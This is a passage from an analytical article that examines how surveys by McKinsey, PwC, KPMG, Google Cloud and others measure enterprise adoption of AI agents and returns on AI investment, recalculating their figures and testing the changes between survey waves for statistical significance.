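Publishers disagree most about full use, where the highest figure is 19 times the lowest. Whether agents are "fully implemented" is a matter of judgement, whereas a company can check whether an agent is answering customers today. An executive whose company had finished installing one agent might reasonably choose "fully implemented" in Salesforce's survey, but could choose "partial scale" in Capgemini's. Salesforce's 38% is also hard to reconcile with its finding that only 40% of the same executives said they had fully implemented predictive AI, such as sales forecasting,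 which companies had been using for many years before agents came on the market. Some executives probably counted older products as agents, or one successful project as full implementation.

### Taking McKinsey's and PwC's figures apart

Singla and colleagues' 62% consists of the 23% scaling agents somewhere in the organisation and another 39% that had begun experimenting. The 39% in turn combines two phases. McKinsey's 2026 edition gives the 2025 results again by company size. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 27% were scaling agents, 18% were piloting them and 25% were experimenting. Among smaller organisations, the shares were 21%, 14% and 23%. About 38% of the 2025 respondents worked at the larger organisations, so the share that had reached at least the pilot phase was roughly:

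0.38 × (27% + 18%) + 0.62 × (21% + 14%) ≈ 39%

The same method gives about 23% for scaling and 63% for at least experimenting. Both are close to the published totals, so the estimate should be sound. McKinsey could have published 62%, 39% or 23% as its adoption figure using the same survey answers.

The figure for any single business function is much lower, at no more than 10%, because companies scale agents in different functions. A company scaling an agent in its IT help desk and another scaling one in marketing both count towards the 23%, but each adds to the figure for only one function. Most organisations that were scaling agents did so in one or two functions. If they averaged two, then out of 100 companies, 23 would be scaling agents in a total of 46 functions. Spread over the survey's 11 functions, that is about four companies per function. The function figure is therefore more useful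 to a software vendor that wants to know how many marketing departments are rolling out agents, since the 23% would greatly overstate its market.

It is less clear how little use of agents was enough for a company to count toward PwC's 79%. A further 18% of respondents said their companies were not using agents, which leaves only about 3% for any other answer. Nearly all companies running trials must therefore have answered either "adopting" or "not using", and most probably chose "adopting". This makes the 79% more comparable to McKinsey's 62% than to its 23%.

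Of the adopters, 35% described their adoption as broad and another 17% as full, in almost all workflows and functions. As shares of everyone PwC asked, these are:

- broad adoption: 0.79 × 35% ≈ 28%
- full adoption: 0.79 × 17% ≈ 13%
- broad or full adoption: about 41%

The remaining 38% of all respondents worked at companies adopting agents to a lesser extent. PwC reports that 68% said half or fewer of their employees deal with agents in their daily work. If that is a share of adopters, as the context suggests, at least 20% of adopters (52% + 68% − 100%) claimed broad or full adoption even though half or fewer of their staff dealt with agents. They could be right, because some agents run where few employees see them. But PwC's warning about excitement applies here, and PwC adds that reports of full adoption are often "not evidence of widespread transformation".

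PwC's results for business functions also mix use with intentions. It found that 57% were using agents in customer service or planned to do so within six months, while McKinsey found that no more than 10% were scaling them in any one function. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because PwC's includes companies that only planned to use agents and McKinsey's leaves out those still at the pilot stage.

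### CrewAI and G2

CrewAI's survey announcement, *The state of agentic AI in 2026* (2026), says that 65% of enterprises already use AI agents and that 81% have fully adopted agentic AI or are scaling it. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, reported both figures as shares of respondents. If both figures have the same base and "agents" means the same thing in each, at least 16% of the companies have fully adopted or are scaling agentic AI but do not already use agents.

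CrewAI may have put the question about scaling only to companies that use agents. In that case 81% of the 65%, or about 53% of all respondents, were scaling agents or had fully adopted them. Or "AI agents" may have been one item on a list of AI tools, and some executives with agentic systems may have ticked a different item. This second explanation fits the rest of the survey better, because every respondent named at least one business unit that was benefiting from agentic AI, which would be strange if 35% of their companies had none. If CrewAI surveyed only companies that already had some form of agentic AI, neither percentage describes large companies in general.

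CrewAI also reports that companies had automated 31% of their workflows with agentic AI on average. The Agile Brand Guide's *Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a summary of the full report, reports that 90% of organisations had automated less than half of their workflows and 57% had automated between 25% and 49%. So about 67% had automated at least a quarter. If only 65% use agents, that group must include some companies that use none. It is much more likely that the figures cover different groups of respondents or that respondents understood the questions differently.

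We can't tell how much of the work at these companies agents do without knowing which companies each percentage covers. If the 31% is an average over users, and 65% of companies are users, the average over all companies is about 20%. If the 31% already includes non-users, the average over all companies is 31%. "Full adoption" also doesn't mean that agents do most of the work. According to The Agile Brand Guide, 37% of respondents reported full adoption across many workflows, but only about 10% had automated at least half of their workflows. At least 27% therefore reported full adoption while running most of their workflows without agents.

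G2 reports that 57% of companies have agents in production, 22% are running pilots and 21% have not reached the pilot stage. These add up to 100%, with no separate category for companies that have no interest in agents. Yet G2 says elsewhere that three in four companies had invested in agents in the past year, and it asked those that had not bought any for their reasons. Either G2 counted the companies without agents in the group before the pilot stage, or it left them out of the chart. In the second case, the 57% applies only to the three-quarters that had invested, and about 43% of all respondents have agents in production.

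G2's forecast gives another reason to doubt that 57% of all companies had agents in production in August 2025. G2 predicts that a majority of investing companies will reach production by the end of 2026, but if the 57% figure were right, that would already have been true when G2 published the forecast. The respondents also influence software purchases, so companies not shopping for software were probably underrepresented. The safer figure to quote is therefore 43%, though G2 claims in its chart's headline that most business-to-business companies have agents in production.

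### How far the figures agree

The table below compares the 2025 figures at the same stages, converted to shares of all respondents where possible. Some entries are ranges because the publisher's categories do not match the stage.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Trials, pilots or more | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | April 2025 | 79% | 41–79% |
| Capgemini Research Institute | April 2025 | 37% | 14% |
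| Google Cloud | April–June 2025 | Not available | About 41% |
| Singla and colleagues (McKinsey) | June–July 2025 | 62% | 23–39% |
| G2 | August 2025 | 59–79% | 43–57% |
| KPMG | Third quarter of 2025 | 97% | 42% |

PwC's range for live use starts at 41% because companies with broad adoption must have agents doing real work. It extends higher because some of the other adopters may too. McKinsey's range runs from the share that were scaling agents to the share that had at least a pilot, because some of its pilots are trials and others are single agents in everyday use. Google Cloud's 41% comes from the earlier conversion from AI users to all organisations.

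The headline figures from PwC and McKinsey were 56 points apart. The six surveys agree considerably better on live use, where five are compatible with a figure of roughly 40% for mid-2025. This does not show that 40% of all companies had working agents, because KPMG surveyed only large companies, G2 surveyed people who buy software, and the ranges are wide enough to make agreement fairly easy.

Figures for large companies in 2026 are also close to each other. KPMG found that 54% had deployed agents in the first quarter. Its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q4 2025* (2026) had put the share at 26%, and the jump raises questions about how KPMG counts deployment. In McKinsey's survey in May and June, 40% of large organisations were scaling agents and another 17% were piloting them, so live use was between 40% and 57%.

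Capgemini's 14% is the exception in 2025, when other surveys found much higher adoption. It reports that 12% of organisations had implemented agents at partial scale and 2% at full scale, with another 23% running pilots. Capgemini was surprised that the figures were so high, and says it reconfirmed responses because they showed "remarkably fast adoption". The sample cannot explain why its result was lower than others. According to ActuIA's *Trust, Key to Human–AI Collaboration in the Age of Agentic AI*, the companies all had more than $1 billion in revenue and had all begun exploring agentic AI, which should have raised the result. Another 2025 Capgemini report gives a higher share, but only for early adopters of generative AI. Merkur's *Agentic AI integration set to accelerate this year* (2025) reports that around 30% of those companies had integrated agents into their operations.

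Timing explains part of the difference. Capgemini's April figure of 14% at partial or full scale lies between KPMG's 11% for the first quarter and 33% for the second. But PwC also did its survey in April, and 41% of its respondents reported broad or full adoption. PwC surveyed only Americans, but that probably does not explain the gap, since Google Cloud found lower adoption in North America than in any other large region. The more likely causes are that PwC's respondents counted features in ordinary business software as agents, that adopting agents "broadly" is easier to claim than implementing them at scale, and that the two firms reached different kinds of executive. The published results do not show how much each of these contributed.

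## Reading a change from one wave to the next

Comparing two waves of the same survey can still go wrong, although it should avoid most of these problems because one publisher asks the same kind of company the same question each time. In KPMG's quarterly survey of large American companies, the share of organisations with deployed agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025. It then fell to 26%, and a quarter later it had more than doubled.

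| Wave | Deployed | Piloting | Exploring | Respondents | *z* for the change in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | 65% | 25% | 130 (assumed) | – |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 57% | 10% | 130 (assumed) | 4.3 |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 55% | 2% | 130 | 1.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 62% | About 12% (the remainder) | 130 | −2.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 54% or 55% | 30% | 14% | 237 | 5.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 35% | 10% | 204 | −0.4 |
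| Q3 2026 | 62% | Not published | Not published | 204 (assumed) | 1.8 |

### Testing the fall for chance

The last column compares each change with the differences that chance alone tends to produce between two random samples. The formula is:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares in the two waves, *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of respondents, and *p* is the share in both waves combined. For the fall from 42% to 26%, *p* is 0.34 and the square root is 0.059. Dividing −0.16 by 0.059 gives a *z* of −2.7. If the true share had not changed, two random samples of 130 would differ by at least this much about once in 150 attempts. Researchers usually call a change statistically significant if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance once in 20 attempts.

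The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the test, like the margin of error, assumes random samples, and it can't detect a change in who answered or in how they understood the question.

The rise from 33% to 42% just before the fall is less statistically significant than the fall itself. Its *z* is 1.5, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in seven attempts. KPMG nevertheless announced in September 2025 that deployment was accelerating, and Lichtenberg (2025), in the Fortune article *From ‘fear factor’ to ‘cognitive fatigue’*, wrote that it had entered "a period of hyper-growth". KPMG published the fall three months later. The whole rise from 11% to 42% is much too large to be due to chance, but nearly all the evidence for growth comes from the increase between the first and second quarters.

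The tables in the fourth-quarter release, which cover 305 answers, probably belong to a separate survey. This matters for the test because *z* would be −3.3 if 305 people had produced the 26%. KPMG's *AI Agents Move from Pilots to Production Across Industries* (2026) reports a survey of more than 100 leaders in each of three sectors: banking; technology, media and telecommunications; and asset management and private equity. The average of the three sectors' answers about agents and the workforce matches the 305-answer table to within a percentage point on all nine rows where anyone agreed. The same sectors average 33% for deployment, so the 26% must come from other respondents, most likely the 130 that KPMG names.

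### Different respondents

KPMG does not say whether the same people answered in both quarters. The large shifts in some of the other answers are the best evidence that the two groups differed or that KPMG changed its questions.

| What respondents reported | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation has deployed agents | 42% | 26% | 54% |
| Agents have already changed entry-level hiring | 18% | 64% | 64% |
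| Employees resist agents | At most 2% | 46% | 5% |
| New companies built around AI are taking market share | 14% | 76% | Not published |
| Average planned AI investment over 12 months | $130 million | $124 million | $207 million |

Large companies don't change this quickly. In the third quarter, 18% had changed their entry-level hiring and another 56% expected to do so within a year. For the share to reach 64% by the fourth quarter, most of that second group would have had to change their hiring within about three months. It is even harder to believe that employees at nearly half of large companies began resisting agents in the autumn and almost all of them had stopped by March.

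However, planned investment hardly changed between the third and fourth quarters, and the share of leaders expecting a measurable return within a year rose only from 57% to 59%. If KPMG had surveyed a completely different kind of company, these answers should have changed too. The mix of respondents may still have shifted in some other way, for example towards executives who work less closely with technology.

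A different mix of industries could explain part of the fall. In the fourth quarter, 40% of banks were deploying agents, compared with 24% of asset managers and private equity firms. In a survey of only these two groups, a sample with 80% banks would give a deployment figure of 37%, and one with 20% banks would give 27%. The figure could therefore drop by 10 points without any company changing what it does. But industry mix is unlikely to explain all 16 points, because even a sample made up entirely of banks, which had the highest rate of the three sectors, would have given only 40%.

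### A stricter idea of an agent

Executives may also have become choosier about what they call an agent. Steve Chase, who leads KPMG's AI work, suggested this when the firm published the 26% figure, saying that leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". This is plausible, since agent washing was getting attention at the time, and a company could easily have reclassified a tool it called an agent the previous summer as an assistant.

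For a stricter definition of an agent to explain the whole fall, 16 of every 42 companies with deployed agents, or 38%, would have had to reclassify all their agents within about a quarter, and no other company could have deployed its first. The share of companies with deployed agents then more than doubled in the next wave, so by March either executives would have had to loosen their definitions again or a great many companies would have had to deploy agents that met the stricter standard.

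A fixed definition in the question would limit this kind of drift, but KPMG's decks from the third quarter of 2025 through the second quarter of 2026 include neither the wording of the deployment question nor its base.

The missing base also makes the figures harder to interpret. According to the third-quarter release, 95% of technology departments were using agents, although only 42% of organisations had deployed any. The 95% must therefore be a share of some smaller group or include pilots. The three stages also add up to about 100% in every wave of 2025, which leaves no share for companies with no interest in agents. McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 30% of respondents from large organisations reported no use of agents. KPMG may have counted such companies as "exploring", or it may have left them out of the base. If it left them out in only some waves, the trend would change even without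 any change in adoption.

### Withdrawn deployments

Some companies probably did switch agents off. In the fourth quarter, 26% of leaders named budget constraints as a barrier to deployment, up from 14% in the third quarter, and 25% named a lack of trust or support from leadership, up from 8%. Both increases are consistent with companies reconsidering their use of agents.

Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of business leaders in KPMG's global survey had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) gives the survey's dates as 28 April to 25 May 2026. The American wave ran on the same dates, and its deployment figure was steady at 53%. Scaling back can evidently be common without lowering the share of companies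 that have at least one agent, because a company that cuts its agents from ten to three still has agents deployed.

Withdrawals alone could cause a 16-point fall only if 38% of companies with agents removed every one of them and no other company deployed any. Those companies would also have been planning to spend almost as much on AI as before. Withdrawals are therefore the least likely main cause. A change in respondents or in the questionnaire fits the other answers best, perhaps combined with a stricter idea of what an agent is.

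### KPMG's reply

KPMG reported the fall in its press release, but added that the number "does not reflect the reality KPMG is observing among leading enterprises". It said that leaders among its clients and in its own business had moved beyond their first deployments and were preparing to run larger systems of agents.

This could be true, but it doesn't explain the 26%. The survey is meant to describe large companies in general, but the reply covers only the leading ones. If the leaders were expanding while the overall share fell, many other companies must have been cutting back, which would be a more interesting finding than KPMG's. Clients who pay a consultancy for help with agents are also more likely than other companies to be expanding their use.

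KPMG was less cautious when the figure went up. In September, Chase said that agents were already delivering measurable returns, and the release did not include a warning that executives might be using the word "agent" loosely. If definitions were changing enough to make the 26% misleading, the 42% needed the same warning. The comparison in KPMG's fourth-quarter slides also needs it, since they leave out the 42% and describe the 26% as "more than double 11% in Q1".

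The next wave gives the reply some support. The share of companies piloting agents fell from 62% to 30% while the share deploying them rose by 28 points, as one would expect if companies had spent the autumn preparing their agents and launched them early in 2026. But KPMG also changed the survey that quarter, so the rise is weak evidence.

### What changed in 2026

KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026) announced that the American survey had become part of a global one covering 20 countries. The American sample grew from 130 to 237, then shrank to 204 in the second quarter. KPMG also began to build the deployment figure from several categories. In the first quarter of 2026 it was the sum of:

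- scaling or deploying agents: 40%
- orchestrating agents, meaning coordinating several of them across workflows: 9%
- developing systems of multiple agents: 6%

A company developing a system may not have deployed it yet, so the last category may not belong in a deployment figure. Without it, the total would be 49%.

The March release also gives a different history of the series. It dates the 33% to the second quarter of 2024, a year too early, and then goes straight to 54%, omitting both the 42% and the 26%. A reader who saw only this release would think deployment had risen without interruption.

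In the second quarter of 2026 the total was 53%, which KPMG reasonably called steady. The components moved more. Orchestrating doubled from 9% to 18%, while scaling across multiple functions fell to 29%. The second-quarter slides give the first-quarter figure for scaling as 33%, but the first-quarter slides give it as 40%. The 40% is probably right, since the first-quarter stages then add up to 99%, compared with 92% if scaling was 33%. The fall to 29% is statistically significant if scaling started at 40% (*z* = −2.4), but not if it started at 33%.

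For the third quarter, KPMG's *A stronger case for AI value emerges with increase in governance* reports a rise from 53% to 62%. The page gives no sample size. If both waves had 204 respondents, *z* is 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The same rise would reach that threshold with about 232 respondents in each wave. A real increase is quite possible, but if there were none, chance would still produce a difference this large about one time in 15.

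It is unclear whether the 62% includes pilots. KPMG first describes it as the share of executives reporting "deployment of AI agents", and further down the page as the share of organisations "building, testing, or deploying" them. Testing would normally include pilots. If it does here, the 62% should be compared with the previous quarter's deployment and pilot figures combined, or 88%, and the share would have fallen by 26 points. More likely, KPMG added up the same categories as before and described them loosely.

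If so, the whole rise came from multi-agent systems, which went from 6% to 25%, and the other categories would have fallen from 47% to 37%. KPMG describes the 25% in one place as organisations developing or implementing such systems and in another as organisations that have deployed them.

KPMG's figures for individual industries change even more. Among asset managers and private equity firms, deployment was 24% in late 2025, 39% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second. With 100 respondents in each of the 2026 waves, the fall from 39% to 19% has a *z* of −3.1, which is larger in size than the *z* for the fall from 42% to 26%. KPMG reported the 19% without mentioning the 39%. The technology figure rose from 36% to 80% in one quarter, but the earlier group also included media and telecommunications companies.

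### McKinsey's annual series

McKinsey's series has only two data points for agents, but they are easier to compare. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. At smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%.

McKinsey's survey had 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026 and, judging by their share of the sample, about 750 in 2025. With samples of that size, the change has a *z* of about 5. McKinsey's weighting makes the results less precise than this calculation implies, but even if it doubled the variance, *z* would be 3.6.

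McKinsey also used the same definition of an agent and the same base in both years. If executives everywhere had started to use the word "agent" more loosely, the figure should have risen at small companies too. It did not, so whatever caused the rise must have affected mainly large companies.

The questionnaire, rather than real growth, may explain some of the increase. In 2026 McKinsey also asked separately about software coding agents, which may have reminded some respondents to count these tools when they answered the question about business functions. This would raise the figure more at large organisations, where 31% were scaling coding agents, compared with about two in ten overall. McKinsey doesn't publish the order of its questions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

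The trend also depends on the stage of adoption measured. The share of large organisations using agents at all, including in experiments, rose only from 70% to 73%. Most of the growth in scaling came from organisations that were already trying agents and began to scale them. At smaller organisations, pilots rose from 14% to 18% and experiments fell from 23% to 19%, so they also made some progress that the flat 22% does not show.

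### What a trend needs

A change between waves is trustworthy only if the publisher asked the same question both times, with the same definition and answer options. A publisher that has to change the wording should say so, as McKinsey does for its longer series on AI use of any kind. That figure fell from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, and a note under the chart shows that the definition changed that year, so readers can see that the drop may not be real. KPMG's readers had only a remark from Chase about changing definitions, with no questionnaire to check it against.

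The base must also stay the same. If a publisher asks all companies in one year and only AI users in the next, adoption will appear to rise. If 80 out of 100 companies use AI and 40 use agents, the figure would go from 40% to 50% even though the number of companies using agents hasn't changed.

Finally, the publisher needs either the same respondents or a sample whose make-up stays stable. Repeat respondents are better for measuring change. Suppose the same 130 companies had answered KPMG in both quarters, with 55 reporting agents the first time and 34 the second. KPMG could then have counted the companies that switched, perhaps 25 that no longer reported agents and four that had started to. For repeat respondents, *z* depends only on the switchers:

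z = (4 − 25) ÷ √(4 + 25) = −3.9

Surveying the same respondents in both waves would give stronger evidence of a fall than surveying two separate samples, and KPMG could have phoned the 25 companies to ask whether they had removed their agents or just stopped calling them that. But people drop out of repeat surveys over time, and those who remain may be the most interested in AI. McKinsey had 552 repeat respondents in 2026 but has not published their answers on agents separately.

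A publisher that recruits new respondents for each wave can keep the sample stable by fixing the shares of each industry, company size and job level, or by weighting the answers to the same mix. KPMG publishes its revenue threshold but not the industries or job titles in its main sample, so readers can't tell whether the mix changed between the 42% and 26% results.

In a quarterly series like KPMG's, comparing waves a year apart is safer than comparing neighbouring quarters, because real growth has had longer to build up while the errors in each wave are no larger. KPMG's deployment figure rose by 20 points between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and by the same amount between the third quarters. McKinsey's figure for large organisations rose by 13 points over about the same period. Excluding companies that are developing multi-agent systems from KPMG's figure for the second quarter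 of 2026 reduces the second-quarter rise to 14 points. Both series therefore support substantial growth at large companies between mid-2025 and mid-2026, probably by 13 to 20 points, but KPMG's figures do not show in which quarters it happened.

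## What a return-on-investment question asks

Few surveys ask executives to calculate their return on AI. Most ask an easier question, such as when executives expect a return, whether staff have become more productive, or whether returns are growing. Publishers and journalists tend to call all the answers "ROI". Google Cloud's 74% figure for 2025, one of the best-known examples, depends heavily on how the company asked the question and counted the answers.

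### The "at least one" effect

Google Cloud asked executives "in what timeframe" they expected generative AI to deliver a return in several areas of their business. The 74% is the share who said they were already seeing a return in at least one area. *The ROI of Gen AI*, the 2024 edition of the survey, shows the answer options. For each of eight areas, including sales and marketing, individual productivity and manufacturing, executives could choose "Seeing ROI now" or one of four later periods, from the next year to more than five years away. The published options include none for executives who expect no return at all.

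The figures for single areas are much lower. In 2025, 39% of executives saw a return in individual productivity, 37% in customer experience and field service, and 33% in sales and marketing. Suppose that a return in one of these areas made a return in another neither more nor less likely. The share of companies with a return in at least one of the three would then be:

1 − (0.61 × 0.63 × 0.67) ≈ 74%

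The exact match with the published figure is a coincidence. The calculation only illustrates how fast such shares add up, because the survey covered more than three areas and the answers are correlated. A company with good data and skilled staff is likely to do well in several areas at once. With eight independent areas at 33% each, 96% of companies would see a return in at least one. If the same companies saw returns in every area, the figure would be no higher than 39%, the highest share for any single area. Google Cloud's 74% lies between these extremes.

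A company can therefore count towards the 74% while losing money on generative AI as a whole. If it gains $50,000 from faster emails and loses $400,000 on a failed customer-service project, its chief executive can truthfully report a return in one area. The question also doesn't cover the size of the return.

The 33% is a better guide than the 74% for a manager deciding whether to fund a marketing project. Even the 33% is hard to read as a success rate, because its base includes companies that were only planning to use generative AI in sales and marketing and could not yet have seen a return there.

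### Early adopters and returns on agents

The 88% that Google Cloud reports for "agentic AI early adopters" comes from the same question, which does not mention agents. The figure covers returns from any generative AI, so an early adopter whose only return came from a chatbot that drafts emails would count towards it.

Google Cloud's way of choosing these companies also favours a high figure, because a company disappointed by generative AI is unlikely to commit at least half of its future AI budget to agents. An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Out of 1,000 companies, 740 see a return on generative AI. Agents have no effect on returns, but success makes companies more willing to invest, so 16% of the companies with a return commit at least half of their future AI budget to agents, compared with 6% of the rest. The early adopters are then 118 companies with a return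 and 16 without, so 88% of them see a return. They make up 13% of the sample, as they do in Google Cloud's survey.

Among the early adopters, 78% had used generative AI in production for over a year, compared with 52% of all respondents. They also spent 39% of their IT budgets on AI, compared with an average of 26%. Longer use and a larger share of the budget both give a company more chances to see a return in at least one area. Agents may have helped too, but the 88% figure is not enough to tell.

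In a separate question, Google Cloud asked companies which of their deployed agent types had produced a return. The table combines the answers, as THE Journal reports them, with the share of companies using each type.

| Type of agent | Companies with agents that use this type | See a return on it | Early adopters that see a return on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and experience | 49% | 36% | 43% |
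| Marketing | 46% | 33% | 41% |
| Security operations | 46% | 30% | 40% |
| Software development | 40% | 27% | 37% |

The return figures are based on 1,802 respondents, nearly everyone whose organisation had agents. If the 36% is a share of that whole group, about three-quarters of the companies with a customer-service agent saw a return on it. The companies that saw a return would be 19% of the full sample of 3,466, because nearly half had no agents and many others used them for different work. If the 36% is instead a share of the companies with a customer-service agent, the figure for the full sample falls to about 9%.

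Google Cloud's report does not give the share of companies with a return on at least one type of agent, which would be the figure directly comparable to the 74%. If the percentages are all of companies with agents, that share must be at least 36%, and it could be considerably higher.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

THE Journal kept the words "on at least one use case" and attributed the 88% to generative AI, but it headed the columns of agent results "ROI Rate", so a hurried reader could mistake 43% for the size of the return. Its text also ran under a second headline, which said ROI was accelerating, although the 74% had not changed since 2024.

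Others changed the claim itself. PPC Land's *Google Cloud survey reveals 88% ROI spike among AI agent early adopters* reported a return "across multiple business applications", when the original claim was a return on at least one use case. It also reported that companies had a "37% ROI" on customer experience, when 37% was the share of executives who saw any return there. Barrett (2025), in *Google Cloud report finds huge ROI win for early AI agent adopters*, wrote of "significant financial and operational returns", but nobody had asked the early adopters whether their returns were significant.

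Google Cloud was the first to loosen the wording. Its 2024 and 2025 reports both describe the 74% as companies with a return within the first year. But the question is about how soon after the survey a return will arrive, so the answers don't show how long a company had already waited. By 2025, about half of the organisations had used generative AI in production for more than a year. Cloud Wars, a technology news site, repeated the 2024 claim as "positive ROI within year one".

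In a post about the 2025 survey, Google Cloud reported that 63% of executives said generative AI had improved customer experience, then claimed that agents save some organisations 120 seconds per customer contact. The full report attributes the 120 seconds to a study that Google paid the research firm Forrester to carry out. The study describes a "composite organization", a model company that Forrester built from interviews with customers. Readers of the post could easily take the two figures as findings about the same companies.

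### Rising returns in 2026

The next edition, Google Cloud's *From tokenmaxxing to ROI* (2026), replaced the question with one that asked 2,403 executives how their overall financial returns from AI compared with 12 months earlier. Twenty-six percent said the returns were accelerating, 58% said they were steadily increasing, and fewer than 1% said they were declining. The other 16% called them inconsistent or flat, or said it was too early to tell. Parker added the two largest groups to get 84% with increasing returns.

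The new question is better in one respect because it covers financial returns across the whole company, so success in one part of the business no longer determines the answer. But it measures whether returns are increasing, not how high they are. A company whose ROI improved from −60% to −20% has increasing returns but is still losing money. The 84% therefore can't be compared with the previous year's 74%.

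"Accelerating" is also hard to take literally. Returns accelerate if they grow by more this year than last year. Checking this requires figures from at least three dates, but the question gave executives only one earlier date to compare with. Most of the 26% probably meant that returns were growing fast.

It is unclear how many of these executives had financial figures to consult. Asked how their organisation mainly measured success with AI, they answered as follows:

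- operational performance improvements: 36%
- direct financial outcomes: 21%
- strategic business indicators: 18%
- time to value or speed of return: 13%
- a formal framework for tracking value, or reports to executives: 12%

Since 84% reported rising financial returns and 79% mainly used a measure other than direct financial outcomes, at least 63% must have done both (84% + 79% − 100%). Their answers could still be right, because a company can judge its AI mainly by how fast it answers customers and still keep accounts, and measures of speed or value may include money. Even if we also count the last two groups in the list as financial measurement, at least 38% of respondents reported rising financial returns at organisations that mainly measured something else.

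### Benefits without costs

Of the companies adopting agents in PwC's survey, 66% reported higher productivity, 57% cost savings, 55% faster decisions and 54% better customer experience. Those reporting cost savings were about 45% of everyone surveyed. PwC puts these results under the heading "Measurable value is here" but gives no amounts. It did not publish a return on investment, though readers often treat these results as one.

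To calculate the return, a company has to subtract what the agent cost from any cost saving. With an ROI of −13%, executives at the retailer in the worked example could still truthfully tell PwC that agents had raised productivity and saved labour costs.

PwC's base also leaves out many of the companies that expected little from agents. Respondents at companies that did not use agents ranked a lack of clear uses or business value as the main reason. A company that tried an agent, found it worthless and removed it would probably be counted as a non-user, so it could not lower the 66%.

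In Google Cloud's 2026 survey, respondents at 94% of organisations reported the same kind of benefit, saying that agents contribute to cost savings and revenue. They rated the contribution on a scale from none to transformational, and the 94% includes those who chose "minor", which would cover an agent that saves a large bank $10,000 a year.

Respondents to KPMG's global survey were far more likely to report a benefit from AI than an established return on it. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), 76% of 2,145 senior leaders agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value, but only 7% placed their organisation in the "established ROI" phase. The figures a quarter earlier, in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), were 64% and 8%, so perceived value rose by 12 points while the ROI figure barely changed.

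The 7% is too low to use as the share of companies with a return, just as the 76% is too high. Leaders had to choose the one phase out of six that best described their organisation:

| Phase | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 11% | 9% |
| Experimentation | 22% | 19% |
| Strategic planning | 21% | 21% |
| Scaling the technology | 26% | 22% |
| Driving adoption | 13% | 22% |
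| Established ROI | 8% | 7% |

A company that earns a good return from AI in two departments and is extending it to ten more would reasonably choose "driving adoption". KPMG describes the last phase as "meaningful business outcomes with tangible growth opportunity". That description doesn't mention costs and sounds much like meaningful business value. Even so, Consulting.us' *As AI usage matures, leaders facing pressure to show ROI* reported that only 7% of leaders "can report establishing ROI". KPMG had encouraged this reading by describing the 8% in its first report as the only organisations realising measurable enterprise value.

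Only 35% of companies in the global survey had full visibility into what their AI cost to operate. This is a better indication of how many could calculate a return, and it suggests that about two-thirds of large organisations lack a reliable cost figure. Of the companies with full visibility, 15% chose "established ROI", compared with 3% of the others. Companies that watch their costs may earn more from AI, or their executives may simply be more confident about claiming a return once they know both the costs and the gains. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

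### Returns achieved and returns expected

KPMG's American survey combines achieved returns with expected ones. In March 2026, KPMG reported that 62% of leaders had either achieved measurable ROI or expected it in the next 12 months. KPMG does not publish the two shares separately, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, 50% had a return and 12% expected one, or the reverse.

KPMG also says the figure is "up from 59%". In slides from January 2026, it described the 59% as the share of leaders who *expected* measurable ROI within 12 months. Either KPMG changed the question, or it described the same question in two ways. If it changed the question, the whole rise could come from adding companies that already had a return. Chance could also easily produce a three-point rise in samples of 130 and 237.

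"Measurable" ROI in this survey can include benefits other than money. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 83% of leaders counted better analytics for top executives' decisions as a measure of ROI, up from 62% a quarter earlier. By that measure, a company could report ROI from a dashboard that its executives found useful. Productivity, profitability and revenue were also among the leading measures.

Korst and Puntoni asked their 801 respondents what the return on generative AI had been "to date" and, in a separate question, what level of return they believed their organisation would reach within two to three years. Seventy-four percent said the return so far was positive, and about 82% expected a positive return later. If Korst and Puntoni had merged the answers as KPMG did, the combined share would have been at least 82%.

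### What a perceived return rests on

The 74% in the Wharton survey matches Google Cloud's figure, but the question was of a different kind. Korst and Puntoni asked about the organisation's generative AI initiatives as a whole, so a single success was not enough by itself. The 74% combines 35% who called the return significantly positive and 39% who called it positive to a lesser degree. Another 9% were neutral, 3% said it was negative and 12% said it was too early to tell.

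The question began "Based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". This wording lets a marketing director draw on what the finance department knows, which helps when few people see the whole budget. It also allows answers based on hearsay, which probably overstates the return shown in the accounts because people like to talk about their successful projects and may keep quiet about failures.

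Respondents could also call a return significantly positive without any financial gain. The survey's examples were "clear financial returns or major operational improvements", so an executive whose company now answers customers twice as fast could choose this option without knowing whether the improvement had paid for itself.

Korst and Puntoni report that 72% of organisations in the survey formally measured the ROI of generative AI, and 748 of the 801 respondents said which measures they used. The most common measure among those 748 was employee engagement or productivity, such as clicks and hours of use, at 47%. Profits and losses specific to generative AI were tracked by 46%, and 35% tracked how many new employees stayed after their initial training. The 46% who tracked profits and losses make up about 43% of all respondents. Since 74% reported a positive return, at least 31% did so without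 saying that their organisation tracked the profit or loss from generative AI.

Of organisations with revenue between $250 million and $2 billion, 80% reported a positive return, compared with 57% of those with at least $2 billion. Another 25% of the larger organisations said it was too early to tell. Korst and Puntoni suggest that large companies may take longer to connect AI to their older systems. Executives at large companies may also be further from the work and less willing to report a positive return.

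### A calculated return

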